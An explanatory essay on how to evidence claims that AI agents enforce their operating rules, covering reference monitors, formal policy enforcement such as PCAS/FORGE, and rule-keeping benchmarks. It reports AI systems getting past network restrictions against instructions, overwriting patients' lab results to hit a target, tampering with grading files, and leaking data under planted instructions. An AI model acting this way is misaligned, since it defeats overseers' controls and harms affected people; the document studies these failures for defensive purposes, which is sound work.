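# Evidence standards for claims that an AI system enforces its operating rules

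## What the claim says and what could count as evidence

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling tools that edit files, run commands, query databases or send messages. The companies that build and use agents set operating rules, which are stated limits on what the system may do, such as "never publish company code". Many also claim that the system enforces these rules and that the agent cannot gain authority that nobody granted it. Customers, regulators and the companies' own managers need evidence to decide whether to believe these claims, but people who work on the question disagree about what kind of evidence is sufficient.

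Suppose a software company gives a coding agent three rules. The agent may edit its own project branch, a separate line of work that people review before it joins the main code. It may not send code outside the company. It may not change its own permission file, which lists what it may do without asking. Real products resemble this agent. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads rules from settings files. It checks each proposed action against the rules that deny, then those that require a person's approval, then those that allow, and applies the first rule that matches.

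### Enforcement and compliance, authority and capability

The agent might keep code inside the company for either of two reasons. The model may follow the rule in its instructions, which is compliance, or a mechanism may stop the forbidden action even when the model attempts it, which is enforcement. When nothing goes wrong, an outside observer can't tell which one is responsible. According to Anthropic's documentation, the surrounding program applies the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt only "shape what Claude tries to do".

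How strongly compliance supports the claim is partly an empirical question. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compared models with and without the rules in their prompts. Without the rules, the models committed a violation in 95.3% of the risky cases; with them, the average was 40.7%, and individual models ranged from 25% to 85%. The models given the rules also got 5.7% of the harmless cases wrong. The test was severe because the facts that made an action forbidden were in company records the models could not see. Models might well comply more often with a plain ban on publishing code.

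A better figure would still measure only compliance. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an instruction makes forbidden actions less likely but can't stop an agent that goes ahead anyway. They also call it voluntary compliance when an agent chooses whether to consult a rule-checker, because it can skip the check. Enforcement requires a checker that no action can bypass.

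An agent's authority, meaning the effects that the responsible people permit it to bring about, is also distinct from its capability, meaning what it is able to do. The example agent's login may work on every branch in the company's repository, although its authority covers only one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains this by distinguishing authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do this particular thing. A valid login establishes only identity. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a design based on this separation. The agent can plan freely but cannot itself execute designated high-risk actions. For a software release, it must collect signed confirmations from independent sources (the test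 system, the code-review system and a security scanner), and a separate hub authorizes the release only if the confirmations satisfy a fixed policy.

Anyone who confuses a system's authority with its capability will misread the evidence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal evaluation in which OpenAI told a long-running model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions told participants to post on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and it followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions meant to block outside access, then posted its results. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. A clean record from those models would have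 looked like evidence that the barrier was effective, but it would have reflected the models' lack of skill and persistence.

### Where the check sits

An enforcement point is the place in the system where software compares a proposed action with the rules before the action takes effect. In the example, the model first produces text that amounts to a request, such as to upload a file to some address. The program around the model turns this text into a tool call. The enforcement point reads the call, looks up the rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. Nothing leaves the machine before this check. This order is essential because a checker that reads the logs afterwards can raise an alarm, as Kaptein and colleagues note, but cannot prevent the action.

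Surapani and colleagues identify at least six places where a check can run: beside the model, in the software that coordinates the agent's steps, in a wrapper around each tool, at a gateway in front of the tools, in the operating system, and in the service that finally receives the request. A check near the model can take into account that the developer asked for a bug fix and not an upload, but it cannot control calls that take another route. The company's code server, which receives the request, can refuse a write outright, but it often has only a valid login to go on and no information about the task behind the request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes in a survey of such mechanisms that the position of the boundary determines which operations are visible and which effects the check can block. A claim of enforcement is therefore incomplete unless it says where the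 check runs.

### Five claims in one

"The system enforces its rules" sounds like a single statement. It contains five, any of which can fail while the others hold:

1. The written rule matches what its authors meant.
2. Every action that has an effect reaches the check.
3. The check blocks what the rule forbids and passes what it allows.
4. Neither the agent nor an outsider can alter the check.
5. If any of this failed, somebody would notice.

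The rule "may not send code outside the company" doesn't specify whether a contractor counts as outside, or whether a bug report that quotes ten lines counts as code. Errors can also enter when the rule is put into a form that a machine can apply. In Claude Code, a rule in a developer's personal settings that denies reading "/secrets/" blocks a folder of that name inside the settings directory, not the secrets folder in the project. The check works as written but protects the wrong folder. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts the same limit for the hub design, which guarantees faithful enforcement of a stated policy but relies on the organization to state the right one.

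Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the property that every action with an effect passes through the enforcement point. It tends to fail at the edges of a tool. The University of Vermont, in guidance on Claude Code updated in August 2026, describes two enforcement points in the product. Permission rules run inside the agent program before each tool runs. A sandbox maintained by the operating system's kernel confines shell commands and every process they start, but does not govern the built-in tool for reading files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the permission rules on files do not apply to a script that opens files itself. A company that relied on only one mechanism would therefore leave a gap that the other is meant to cover.

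The check can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of forbidden actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted actions it blocks. A low miss rate alone is weak evidence that the check is accurate, because a check that blocked every action would have a miss rate of zero but would make the agent useless.

Some rules also can't be checked by looking at one action alone. Kaptein and colleagues write a rule as a function $\pi(A, P, s^*, \Sigma)$ that gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that the next step breaks the rule. Here $A$ is the agent, $P$ the steps it has taken so far, $s^*$ the step it proposes, and $\Sigma$ a set of facts about all the company's agents. Ordinary access control uses only $A$ and the type of $s^*$. The value is 0 if that type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. This check can't distinguish an agent that posts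 a public comment after reading public documentation from one that posts after reading proprietary code, because the difference is in $P$. The paper reports no experiments, but this point follows from the definitions. When a rule is too vague for a formula, developers may have another model decide. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and Anthropic cautions that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

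The third rule in the example is there to prevent tampering, because an agent that can rewrite its permission file can follow the file's rules and still do anything. Claude Code treats its own settings folder as protected. Anthropic states that the program never automatically approves writes to protected locations, except in sessions where the user has made available a mode that skips permission prompts. So the claim "the agent cannot edit its permissions without a person's approval" is true of some configurations of the product and false of others, and evidence from one configuration does not carry over to another. People can also loosen a check. According to the University of Vermont, users cannot override a denial that administrators have set centrally, but they can widen what the sandbox lets commands read. The check, the rule file and the operating system all belong to the trusted base,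 the parts that must work correctly for the rules to hold.

If nobody notices a failure, the claim still looks true. Noticing failures requires a record that does not depend on the agent's own account. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard evidence, which a fixed procedure can verify without trusting the model, from soft evidence, which counts only if what the model wrote is correct. If the coding agent ends a session by reporting that it sent nothing outside, that report is soft evidence. A gateway's list of outgoing connections is hard evidence, as long as nobody has edited it. To expose edits, Ng and colleagues link the log entries in a chain. Each entry carries a short code computed from its own content and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry invalidates all the later ones.

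### Authority that grows without a decision

The other claim, that the agent cannot gain authority nobody granted, is about change over time. The responsible people set an authority ceiling, which is the most authority they have granted; the authority in force at a given moment may be less. Silent expansion occurs when the authority the agent actually exercises grows without an authorized person deciding that it should, and no record or alarm shows the growth in time.

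Much expansion of permissions is not silent. When Claude Code asks a developer to approve a command and the developer picks "don't ask again", the program can save a standing rule for future sessions in that repository to a settings file. The file then records a decision that a person made. But if the company never gave that developer the right to decide, and nobody opens the file until after the damage has occurred, the expansion is silent in practice.

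This claim can be false even when enforcement is good, and good enforcement can hide the problem. Suppose the coding agent's permission file contains an unapproved line that allows uploads to an outside address. A check that works perfectly will allow those uploads, and testing the check against the file will reveal no error. Finding the error requires comparing the file with a separate record of what the responsible people granted.

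### Why "never" is hard to support

Both claims state that something never happens. One file of company code on a public site refutes the claim of enforcement, but a year without such a file does not establish it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, worked out this logic for computer security in general. A single bad outcome shows that a system does not avoid bad outcomes, but no observation can show that a system will avoid them, because one may not have happened yet. So a system that has a given set of protections and suffers a bad outcome anyway refutes the claim that those protections are sufficient, but no observation can conclusively confirm that claim.

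Even a large number of trials can miss rare failures. If a check lets through one forbidden action in ten thousand and its errors are random, it has about a 90% chance of blocking every one of a thousand forbidden test cases. Attackers also do not pick cases at random, so they may find failures more often than this rate suggests.

A formal proof can cover every case at once, but Herley argues that it has to start from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. If the coding agent's developers prove that code can leave only through the gateway, the proof applies only if the operating system behaves as they described. If that assumption is wrong, an attack can succeed even though the proof is valid, and the first successful attack will reveal the error.

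No observation can refute the claim that a protection is necessary. Refuting the claim that an agent is unsafe without a particular gateway, for example, would require a system that lacks the gateway and is known to be safe, and observation can't establish that a system is safe. New attacks give a company reasons to add protections, but experience never gives it a decisive reason to remove one, so its list of controls may be long only because it has been adding them for years.

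Herley's argument applies to claims about an indefinite future, but evidence can still settle a claim about a fixed period. For example, anyone with complete gateway logs can check whether company code left through the gateway in September. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on Popper's philosophy of science and Lakatos's philosophy of mathematics to propose that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. If that is right, the best evidence for an enforcement claim is a record of serious attempts to refute it and of the repairs made when those attempts succeeded.

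The claim about authority is harder to support in this way because Herley assumes that people recognize a bad outcome when it occurs. Silent expansion is by definition growth that nobody notices in time, so a counterexample may already exist in the system. A company would have an empty list of known expansions whether none had happened or nobody had looked.

### Four kinds of evidence

Engineers can argue from the system's design that a forbidden action cannot take effect. The strictest form of this argument is a mathematical proof. For the coding agent, they might show that its machine can reach the network only through the gateway, and that the gateway blocks every address outside the company. The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumptions about the trusted base.

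In synthetic tests, testers construct cases with a known right answer and run them outside real use. They might give the check five hundred proposed actions, half of which would send code out, and count the misses and false alarms. These are the only numbers in the set that another team can easily reproduce, but they cover only the cases the testers thought of. After its model's unplanned publication, OpenAI wrote, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

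The evidence from deployed monitoring is the operating record, which consists of the logs, alarms, reviews and incident reports that a system produces in real use. The company could examine six months of outgoing connections and compare the permission file every night with the version that managers approved. This evidence covers real work, but only the work that happened to come up and the events that the logs capture.

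In adversarial probing, people or programs search for failures and adapt to what they find. For example, the company might hide a marked file in the agent's project and give an outside team two weeks to get it out. If the team succeeds, the claim is false as stated. If it fails, how strongly that supports the claim depends on the team's skill and access.

There are five views on how much weight each of these should carry. Some people hold that enforcement has to follow from the design, as it does with a reference monitor, a small checker that nothing can bypass or alter. Others want error rates measured in tests, because running systems depart from their designs. Security testers tend to trust neither until someone has seriously attacked the system, because an opponent chooses the cases. A fourth group gives the most weight to the record of real use, because they consider all other evidence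 staged. A fifth group holds that no one kind of evidence is enough and that the developer owes a safety case, a structured written argument that uses the combined evidence to show that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. These groups disagree partly about facts, such as how often assumptions fail in practice and how closely test cases resemble use. They also disagree about the burden of proof, that is, whether a claim that something never happens can stand until somebody finds a counterexample or should be accepted only after somebody has shown why it must hold.

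## The view that enforcement must be shown by design

People who want enforcement shown by design argue that no amount of good behavior can prove that a system will never break a rule. An engineer can work out what a simple mechanism will do in every case, but nobody can do this for a language model, which has billions of parameters and may change its plan because of a sentence on a web page. They therefore want a small component outside the model to check each action, so that the rules hold whatever the model attempts.

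### The reference monitor

The idea is decades older than language models. In 1972 the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, led by James P. Anderson for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, device or other resource against the rules on who may use what. The system must invoke the monitor on every access, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

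For the coding agent, an engineer can turn these requirements into questions about the machine. Can a script open a network connection that does not pass through the gateway? Can the agent's login edit the gateway's list of permitted addresses? Can a reviewer read all of the gateway's code? A gateway that compares each destination with a list could be a short program. A gateway that uses a second language model to judge whether an upload looks harmless is not small enough, because nobody can analyze that model completely either. Claude Code's auto mode checks tool calls in much the same way.

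The trusted base includes the monitor, the operating system, the hardware and the rule file. "Trusted" means that security depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. The model, its prompt and the documents it reads are outside the trusted base. If the design argument is sound, no failure in any of them can produce a forbidden effect.

The main attraction of this approach is that its argument does not depend on any premise about the model's intentions. It still depends on the trusted base having no exploitable flaws, and more capable models are better at finding them. OpenAI's long-running model found one when it got past its network restrictions. Advocates want the trusted base to be as small as possible because each component adds code to check. Full proof is possible for small components. In 2009, researchers at the Australian research center NICTA published a proof that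 the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. Such proofs are expensive, however, and the software around a typical coding agent is much larger and changes more often.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a flawless monitor cannot enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break the rule. Such a mechanism has information only about what the program has done so far in the current run, not about what it will do later or would have done with different inputs.

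Schneider treats a run as a sequence of steps, which may be infinite, and a rule as a condition $\mathcal{P}$ on the set $R$ of all runs that a system can produce. A monitor can enforce the rule only if three conditions hold. The rule must reduce to a test $p$ that each run passes or fails by itself:

$$\mathcal{P}(R) \iff \forall r \in R:\ p(r)$$

Next, no later step may repair a violation. If $r'$ is a finite run that fails the test, every continuation of it by further steps $s$ must fail too:

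$$\neg p(r') \Rightarrow \forall s:\ \neg p(r's)$$

Without this condition the monitor would have to let a violation pass in the hope of a later repair, and the program might halt before the repair came. Finally, every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps. Writing $r[..i]$ for the first $i$ steps of $r$:

$$\neg p(r) \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \neg p(r[..i])$$

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. They require that some bad thing never happens, and any violation occurs at a definite step. Schneider showed that a monitor of this type can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce all of them.

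The monitor can enforce, for example, the rule that the coding agent never writes to the main branch without approval. It starts in a state called "not approved", in which it blocks any write to the main branch. A reviewer's approval moves it to "approved", in which it allows the write. Every run that breaks this rule contains a first unapproved write, and the monitor can stop the agent at that step. Schneider calls this kind of device a security automaton. A practical version would also have to record which version of the code the reviewer saw, so that it can return to "not approved" if the agent changes the code after approval.

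The rule that every request is eventually answered fails the last condition. Even if a developer has waited three days, the agent could still answer later, so no finite run contains a violation. With a ten-minute deadline, the violation would occur at a definite time, and Schneider points out that a maximum waiting time turns a rule about availability into a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the agent still could not enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing and a halted agent cannot answer. The monitor would need to add steps of its own, such as sending an automatic reply after nine minutes.

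The rule that no secret influences public output fails for a different reason. Suppose a confidential file records whether the company will drop a product, and the agent publishes build reports. In one version of the system, every report ends with "build complete". In a second version, the report ends with "build complete" if the product stays and "build finished" if it goes. When the product stays, both versions produce the same run. Only the second version leaks the plan to anyone who knows the pattern, but a monitor watching that run cannot tell which version it is watching. Whether the secret has leaked depends on what the system would have published if the secret had been different. The rule is therefore a property of the whole set of runs, and no test on single runs can express it.

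Advocates of design evidence answer that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the original one, an approach Schneider also describes. For instance, the company could forbid the agent to post anything publicly once it has read a confidential file. If the agent has no other access to the secret, its public posts cannot reveal it. However, the monitor also blocks harmless posts. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids the system to run at all would prevent every leak. The practical value of a stricter rule therefore depends on how much useful work it prevents, which the theorem does not determine.

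### Checking each call, and the path that led to it

The simplest designs for agents check each tool call separately before it runs. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) proposes a design in which a hook in the agent framework passes the call to an authorization service, and people write the rules in ordinary configuration formats. The paper contrasts fixed rules with AgentGuardian, which learns its rules from records of earlier runs. Learned rules can cover new patterns of attack, but they lack the guarantees of rules that people write in advance and can inspect.

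*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) presents a similar check for agents that operate a computer. Developers prepare the policies in advance with the system's help, so no model has to invent rules during the run. Before each function runs, the agent program has a policy service validate the call, and the function can run only if every part of the context it depends on satisfies the rules. Users also get fewer confirmation requests. Both designs count as enforcement only if the agent cannot run a tool without the check.

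To enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps, a monitor must keep a record of those steps rather than check each call separately. In Kaptein and colleagues' example, an agent reads proprietary code and then posts publicly. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses a graph to record how information has moved among agents, tools and databases. Each policy specifies a path through the graph, a condition, and whether to allow the action, deny it or ask the user. In the coding example, a policy could deny the post if the path runs from a confidential file through the agent to a posting tool and the destination is outside the company.

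### How PCAS works

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to systems of several agents. The paper's system, PCAS, takes an existing agent program and a set of formal rules and produces a version of the program with a built-in reference monitor.

The modified program records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the events that depend on it. If one agent reads proprietary code and sends a summary to a second agent, which then proposes a post, the monitor can follow the arrows back from the post to the code. An ordinary log of the second agent's activity would show only an incoming message, and a combined log of both agents would show the order of events but not which of them influenced the post.

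When an agent proposes an action, the monitor intercepts it and collects every earlier event that the action depends on. A policy engine then evaluates the rules against this history and the agent's verified identity and role. The action goes ahead only if some rule allows it and no rule denies it. If the monitor refuses, the agent receives a message explaining why and often suggesting a permitted alternative.

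The rules are written in a language derived from Datalog, a logic language in which a definition can refer to itself. Under one rule, an event depends on whatever led to it directly. Under another, it also depends on whatever those earlier events depended on. With these two rules the monitor can follow chains of any length. Datalog also guarantees that evaluation finishes; a check that never finished would stall the agent.

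Palumbo and colleagues state the guarantee formally. Let $C(S,P)$ be the modified program that PCAS makes from system $S$ and policy $P$. The compiler is correct if

$$\forall G \in \mathrm{traces}(C(S,P)):\ G \models P$$

where $G$ is the record of a run and $G \models P$ means that the policy allowed every action in it, judged on the history at the time. The model does not appear in the formula. The agents may be faulty or under an attacker's influence, and the property is still supposed to hold.

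A later version of the paper, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, renames the system FORGE and applies it to a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor. The rule blocks a push to the shared repository until security scanners have passed every recent edit. A scan counts for an edit only if the scan's history includes that edit, so the agent cannot satisfy the rule by scanning first and editing afterwards. In a demonstration, the agent wrote a search function with a security flaw and tried to push it. The monitor blocked the push, and the agent ran the scanner, which found the flaw. The agent then repaired the code, and its second push succeeded.

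Other trials compared enforcement with written instructions. In one, an attacker had planted instructions in a file, and GPT-4.1-mini sent secret plans outside the organization in all five runs, although its prompt forbade this. In five more runs, the monitor had a rule against external email once the agent had handled both sensitive and untrusted material. The agent tried to send such email six times, and the monitor blocked every attempt. The agent could still send a legitimate summary to a colleague. The sample is small, but it illustrates the difference between compliance and enforcement, because the agent kept trying to break the rule and never succeeded.

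### Compliance of 93% with no violations

The best-known result for PCAS comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers. Palumbo and colleagues report that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%, with no policy violations in the monitored runs. These figures seem to conflict, since 93% compliance suggests that 7% of the runs broke a rule.

The task pass rates are compatible with the claim of no violations because the two measure different things. On six selected tasks, 43 of 90 runs (48%) passed without the monitor and 84 of 90 (93%) passed with it. The claim of no violations is about the actions the system carried out. Suppose a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's rules forbid. The agent tries it, the monitor refuses, and the agent then gives the customer the wrong answer or gives up. That run fails the task without breaking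 a rule. Palumbo and colleagues attribute the six failures with the monitor to the agents' reasoning.

The monitor refuses every action that its rules forbid, so the number of violations of those rules must be zero if the software works. A higher count would have revealed a bug, but a count of zero provides no information about whether the formal rules matched the airline's written policy.

The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The later version reports results for the full benchmark of 164 tasks, with 1,968 runs in each condition. The pass rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. These gains of about 7 points and 1 point are far smaller than the original 45 points, though the figures are not strictly comparable because one of the three models differs between the two versions. On the airline tasks, the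 pass rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7% for the combinations of task and model in which the monitor blocked at least one action, and stayed at 84.8% for the others. A monitor that seldom intervenes can't raise the average much, though the few actions it blocks may be the ones that matter most.

A pass rate can also conceal violations. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 runs, among the 1,368 shop runs without the monitor, in which the agent had looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, contrary to the shop's policy. Thirteen of these runs received full marks because the benchmark mainly scores the final state of the database. The relevant evidence for a claim of enforcement is therefore the design argument, whose value depends on its assumptions, rather than the 93% or 48% figure.

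### What the proof assumes

The formal rule has to match the written one. Palumbo and colleagues wrote their formal rules with help from Claude Code and reviewed them by hand, but did not try to verify that the rules were complete. Both the airline and the shop require agents to make only one tool call at a time, but the formal policies in the full evaluation omitted this requirement. The monitored system violated none of the encoded rules, but its agents still made several calls at once in 34.0% of their airline tool-call turns, compared with 34.5% without the monitor.

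A formal rule can also be looser than the policy it represents. The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a reservation. The formal version accepts any earlier confirmation in the conversation, regardless of which reservation it was for, so a customer's "yes" to one change could satisfy the rule for another. Even with a valid proof that the monitor enforces this rule, the customer could receive a change she never agreed to.

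Mediation has to be complete, meaning that the monitor must check every channel through which the agent can act. FORGE checks actions that pass through the tool-calling functions and web libraries its developers have connected to the monitor, and Palumbo and colleagues state that it makes no guarantees about other channels. In their test with planted instructions, the monitor blocked almost all of the attackers' aims. The attacks that still succeeded used the agent's final written reply, which the monitor did not check.

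The monitor must also have an accurate history. If a tool starts several tasks at once and one of them sends a message before the graph has recorded it, the monitor may decide on incomplete information. In the VS Code example, the monitor also relies on the scanners, so if a scanner misses a flaw, the rule permits the push. These scanners and the services that record events and evaluate rules belong to the trusted base, which is much larger than the small component Anderson's study described. PCAS formally defines correctness, but its developers leave a machine-checked proof of the compiler to future work, so for now "compliant by construction" is an argument about the design that has not been verified for the code.

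Finally, the system in use has to be the one the engineers analyzed. A developer might run the coding agent on a laptop that has no gateway, or an update might add a tool that isn't connected to the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues note that moving their coding policy to another agent program requires a new list of that program's editing and pushing tools. Conformance tests can help check that a deployed system matches the analyzed design, but the claim then rests partly on testing. A guarantee about each action also doesn't establish whether rights can spread through a series of permitted steps.

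Advocates can accept all of this and still maintain that a design argument is the best evidence available. It gives a reviewer a short list of assumptions to examine instead of an unlimited number of situations in which the model might misbehave. When a failure occurs, the reviewer can usually trace it to the assumption that was wrong. The missing rule about single tool calls, for instance, is easy to state and to add.

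### Rules that resist formal statement

The hardest cases for this view are rules such as "do nothing the user would not approve". This rule is a safety property, as Schneider's theorem requires, because any action the user would reject violates it at a definite step. But a security automaton also needs a test that a program can compute at each step, and nobody knows how to compute what a user would approve. The answer may depend on facts the user has never mentioned or on preferences she has not yet formed.

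One reply is that the agent can ask the user. A monitor can enforce the rule "Do nothing without the user's confirmation", which is stricter than the original as long as the user understands what she confirms. But if the agent performs hundreds of actions an hour, confirming each one becomes a burden, and users are likely to stop reading the requests.

Another reply is to derive a formal policy from the request itself. In the defense that *MasDrift* (2026) describes, a model reads the user's request before the agent starts and writes one rule for each tool. The rule specifies what the tool may act on and whether the agent may use it immediately, only after approval, or never. If the model omits a rule or writes a malformed one, the system requires the user's confirmation for that tool. But if the model misreads the request and writes a well-formed but wrong rule, this check does not catch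 it. Palumbo and colleagues make the same criticism of another system that writes policies during use. That system can enforce its policy exactly, but nothing guarantees that the policy expresses what the user wanted. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require people to set the rules before the run.

A third option is to approximate the user's wishes with facts that the monitor can check. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks in which some runs contain an attacker's instructions. Their "provenance" policy checks whether the user requested the effect of an action and whether its destination came from the user or another trusted source. They compared it with a stricter policy that refuses any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material. In all three conditions below, the agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and received repeated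 reminders of the user's request.

| Condition | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Reminders and provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| Reminders and stricter policy | 33.2% | 0.3% |

Both policies stopped nearly all of the attacks, but the stricter one also blocked more than half of the work that the agent could otherwise do. The provenance policy recovered much of this loss with no measurable increase in successful attacks, so the amount of work lost to a formal rule depends a great deal on how well the rule is chosen. Even the provenance policy reduced the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. A company that finds this loss unacceptable may loosen the rule until it no longer provides the protection that the proof was meant to secure.

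A formal rule can also depend on a model's judgment. In another FORGE deployment, one agent may tell a manager when a person is free but may not reveal why the person is busy. A language model checks each reply for a reason, and the monitor blocks the reply if the model finds one. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this check is probabilistic and that a single miss is a breach of privacy. The monitor guarantees that the check runs every time, but only testing can establish how often the model is right.

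The most defensible reply is to narrow the claim to the effects the company most needs to prevent, such as a release without review or an upload outside the company. The company prevents these by design, as Salfeld-Nebgen's hub does for designated high-risk actions. It only instructs the model to avoid other things the user might disapprove of, and claims no more than compliance with those instructions. The coding agent could still delete a week of useful work on its own branch without violating any enforced rule. But if the assumptions hold, it could not change the main branch without a reviewer's approval, however badly it misunderstood its task.

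## The view that rule-keeping must be measured in tests

A design argument describes the system engineers meant to build. People who put tests first want to know how often the system that was actually built breaks its rules, and they doubt that anyone can find out without running it. The airline trials of PCAS give them some support. The formal policy had left out a written rule, and only a count of the agents' actual calls showed how often the agents broke it.

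A test set also produces a number that another team can check. Two products can be tested on the same cases, and a company can rerun the set overnight whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the gateway. The result covers the whole system, including interactions that no diagram shows. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for assessing agents at this level because a small early error can grow into a harmful action several steps later. They want evaluators to count violations along the way as well as score the final result.

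### Testing the check and testing the agent

A conformance test examines the enforcement component by itself. The tester supplies an input for which the specification defines the correct output, then checks whether the component produces that output. In a behavior test, the tester gives the whole agent a task and records whether the agent breaks a rule.

Microsoft offers conformance tests with its Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT), software that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. *AGT Conformance* describes nine test files, one for each formal specification, and three levels of conformance. One of the six requirements at the lowest level is that an error during policy evaluation must lead to denial and leave a log entry. For the coding agent, a tester could put a broken line in the gateway's rule file, propose an upload, and confirm that the gateway refuses it. Another requirement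 is that a policy that inherits from a parent policy cannot loosen the parent's prohibitions. The tester could write a company policy that forbids uploads and a project policy that allows them, merge the two, and confirm that uploads still fail.

Such tests can settle the cases they cover. The toolkit's specification requires the same input under the same policy to produce the same decision, so passing once is enough for that input until somebody changes the code. A check that relies on a language model, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, doesn't guarantee this, so its testers have to estimate error rates.

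The requirement that every tool call reach the check is harder to test, because it covers all paths and testers can try only the ones they know about. Conformance also doesn't show that the company's rules are the right ones, since a gateway with an empty list of prohibitions could pass every test. Buyers should ask which tests support a stated conformance level, because implementers run the suite themselves and submit a link to the results. Microsoft lists its own .NET version at the middle level, which covers six specifications, but names tests for only two of them.

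### Benchmarks of rule-keeping

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents behave when their rules conflict with a performance target. ODCV-Bench has 40 scenarios, 19 of them in health care and clinical trials. The agent is given instructions that state its role and limits, and it works through a multi-step task in an isolated computing environment. In one scenario, it must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One model treated the other 25 patients' lab results as data-entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them with qualifying values.

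Each scenario has a "mandated" version, in which the user demands the outcome, and an "incentivized" version, in which the user only makes clear that a good result matters. Four language models grade each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as a deliberate violation. A model never grades its own runs for the main score. In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether a violation had occurred, but no person checked the grades.

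The latest results cover 12 models, several of them released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs. The violation rate was 21.2% for GPT-5.5, 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Pressure from the user did not always increase violations. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 25.0% of the incentivized runs and 17.5% of the mandated ones.

When the researchers later asked the models to grade their own violations, the models usually rated them as unethical. Grok 4.20 did so for 46 of its 49 violations, and GPT-5.5 for 14 of its 17. A written quiz on the rules would have predicted little about what these agents did, which is a good reason to test conduct.

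Li, Fung and colleagues also ran older versions of nine models on the same scenarios. The violation rate rose in four product families and fell in five. Four of the nine comparisons appear below, with 95% intervals for the change.

| Versions | Older | Newer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
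| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

Only the rises for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than sampling noise. If a company had approved an agent running on GPT-5.1 and then upgraded the model, the design of its gateway would have given it no reason to expect such a change.

These scores measure compliance. The researchers deliberately left gaps in some of the environments' checks to find out whether agents would exploit them, so the 62.8% figure indicates how much rule-breaking an enforcement mechanism might have to prevent, not how often any such mechanism fails.

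Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, measure compliance and enforcement separately. In their benchmark, ToolGym-GI, an agent must repair a faulty program so that it passes a check. The agent can write to any file, but the rules forbid it from altering the tests, reading secrets, or changing the policy or the logs. The researchers count the forbidden actions that the agent proposes and those that take effect. Without a gate, two small open models tried to alter the files used to grade them in 27% and 31% of runs. Each model did so in all 12 runs on its hardest group of tasks, but rarely or never on tasks it could solve honestly.

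No forbidden action took effect when a gate judged each action by its effect. As with PCAS, this result follows from the design if the software works. It is still informative because the count of proposals shows that the gate had forbidden actions to stop.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

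$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 trials with no violations, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%.

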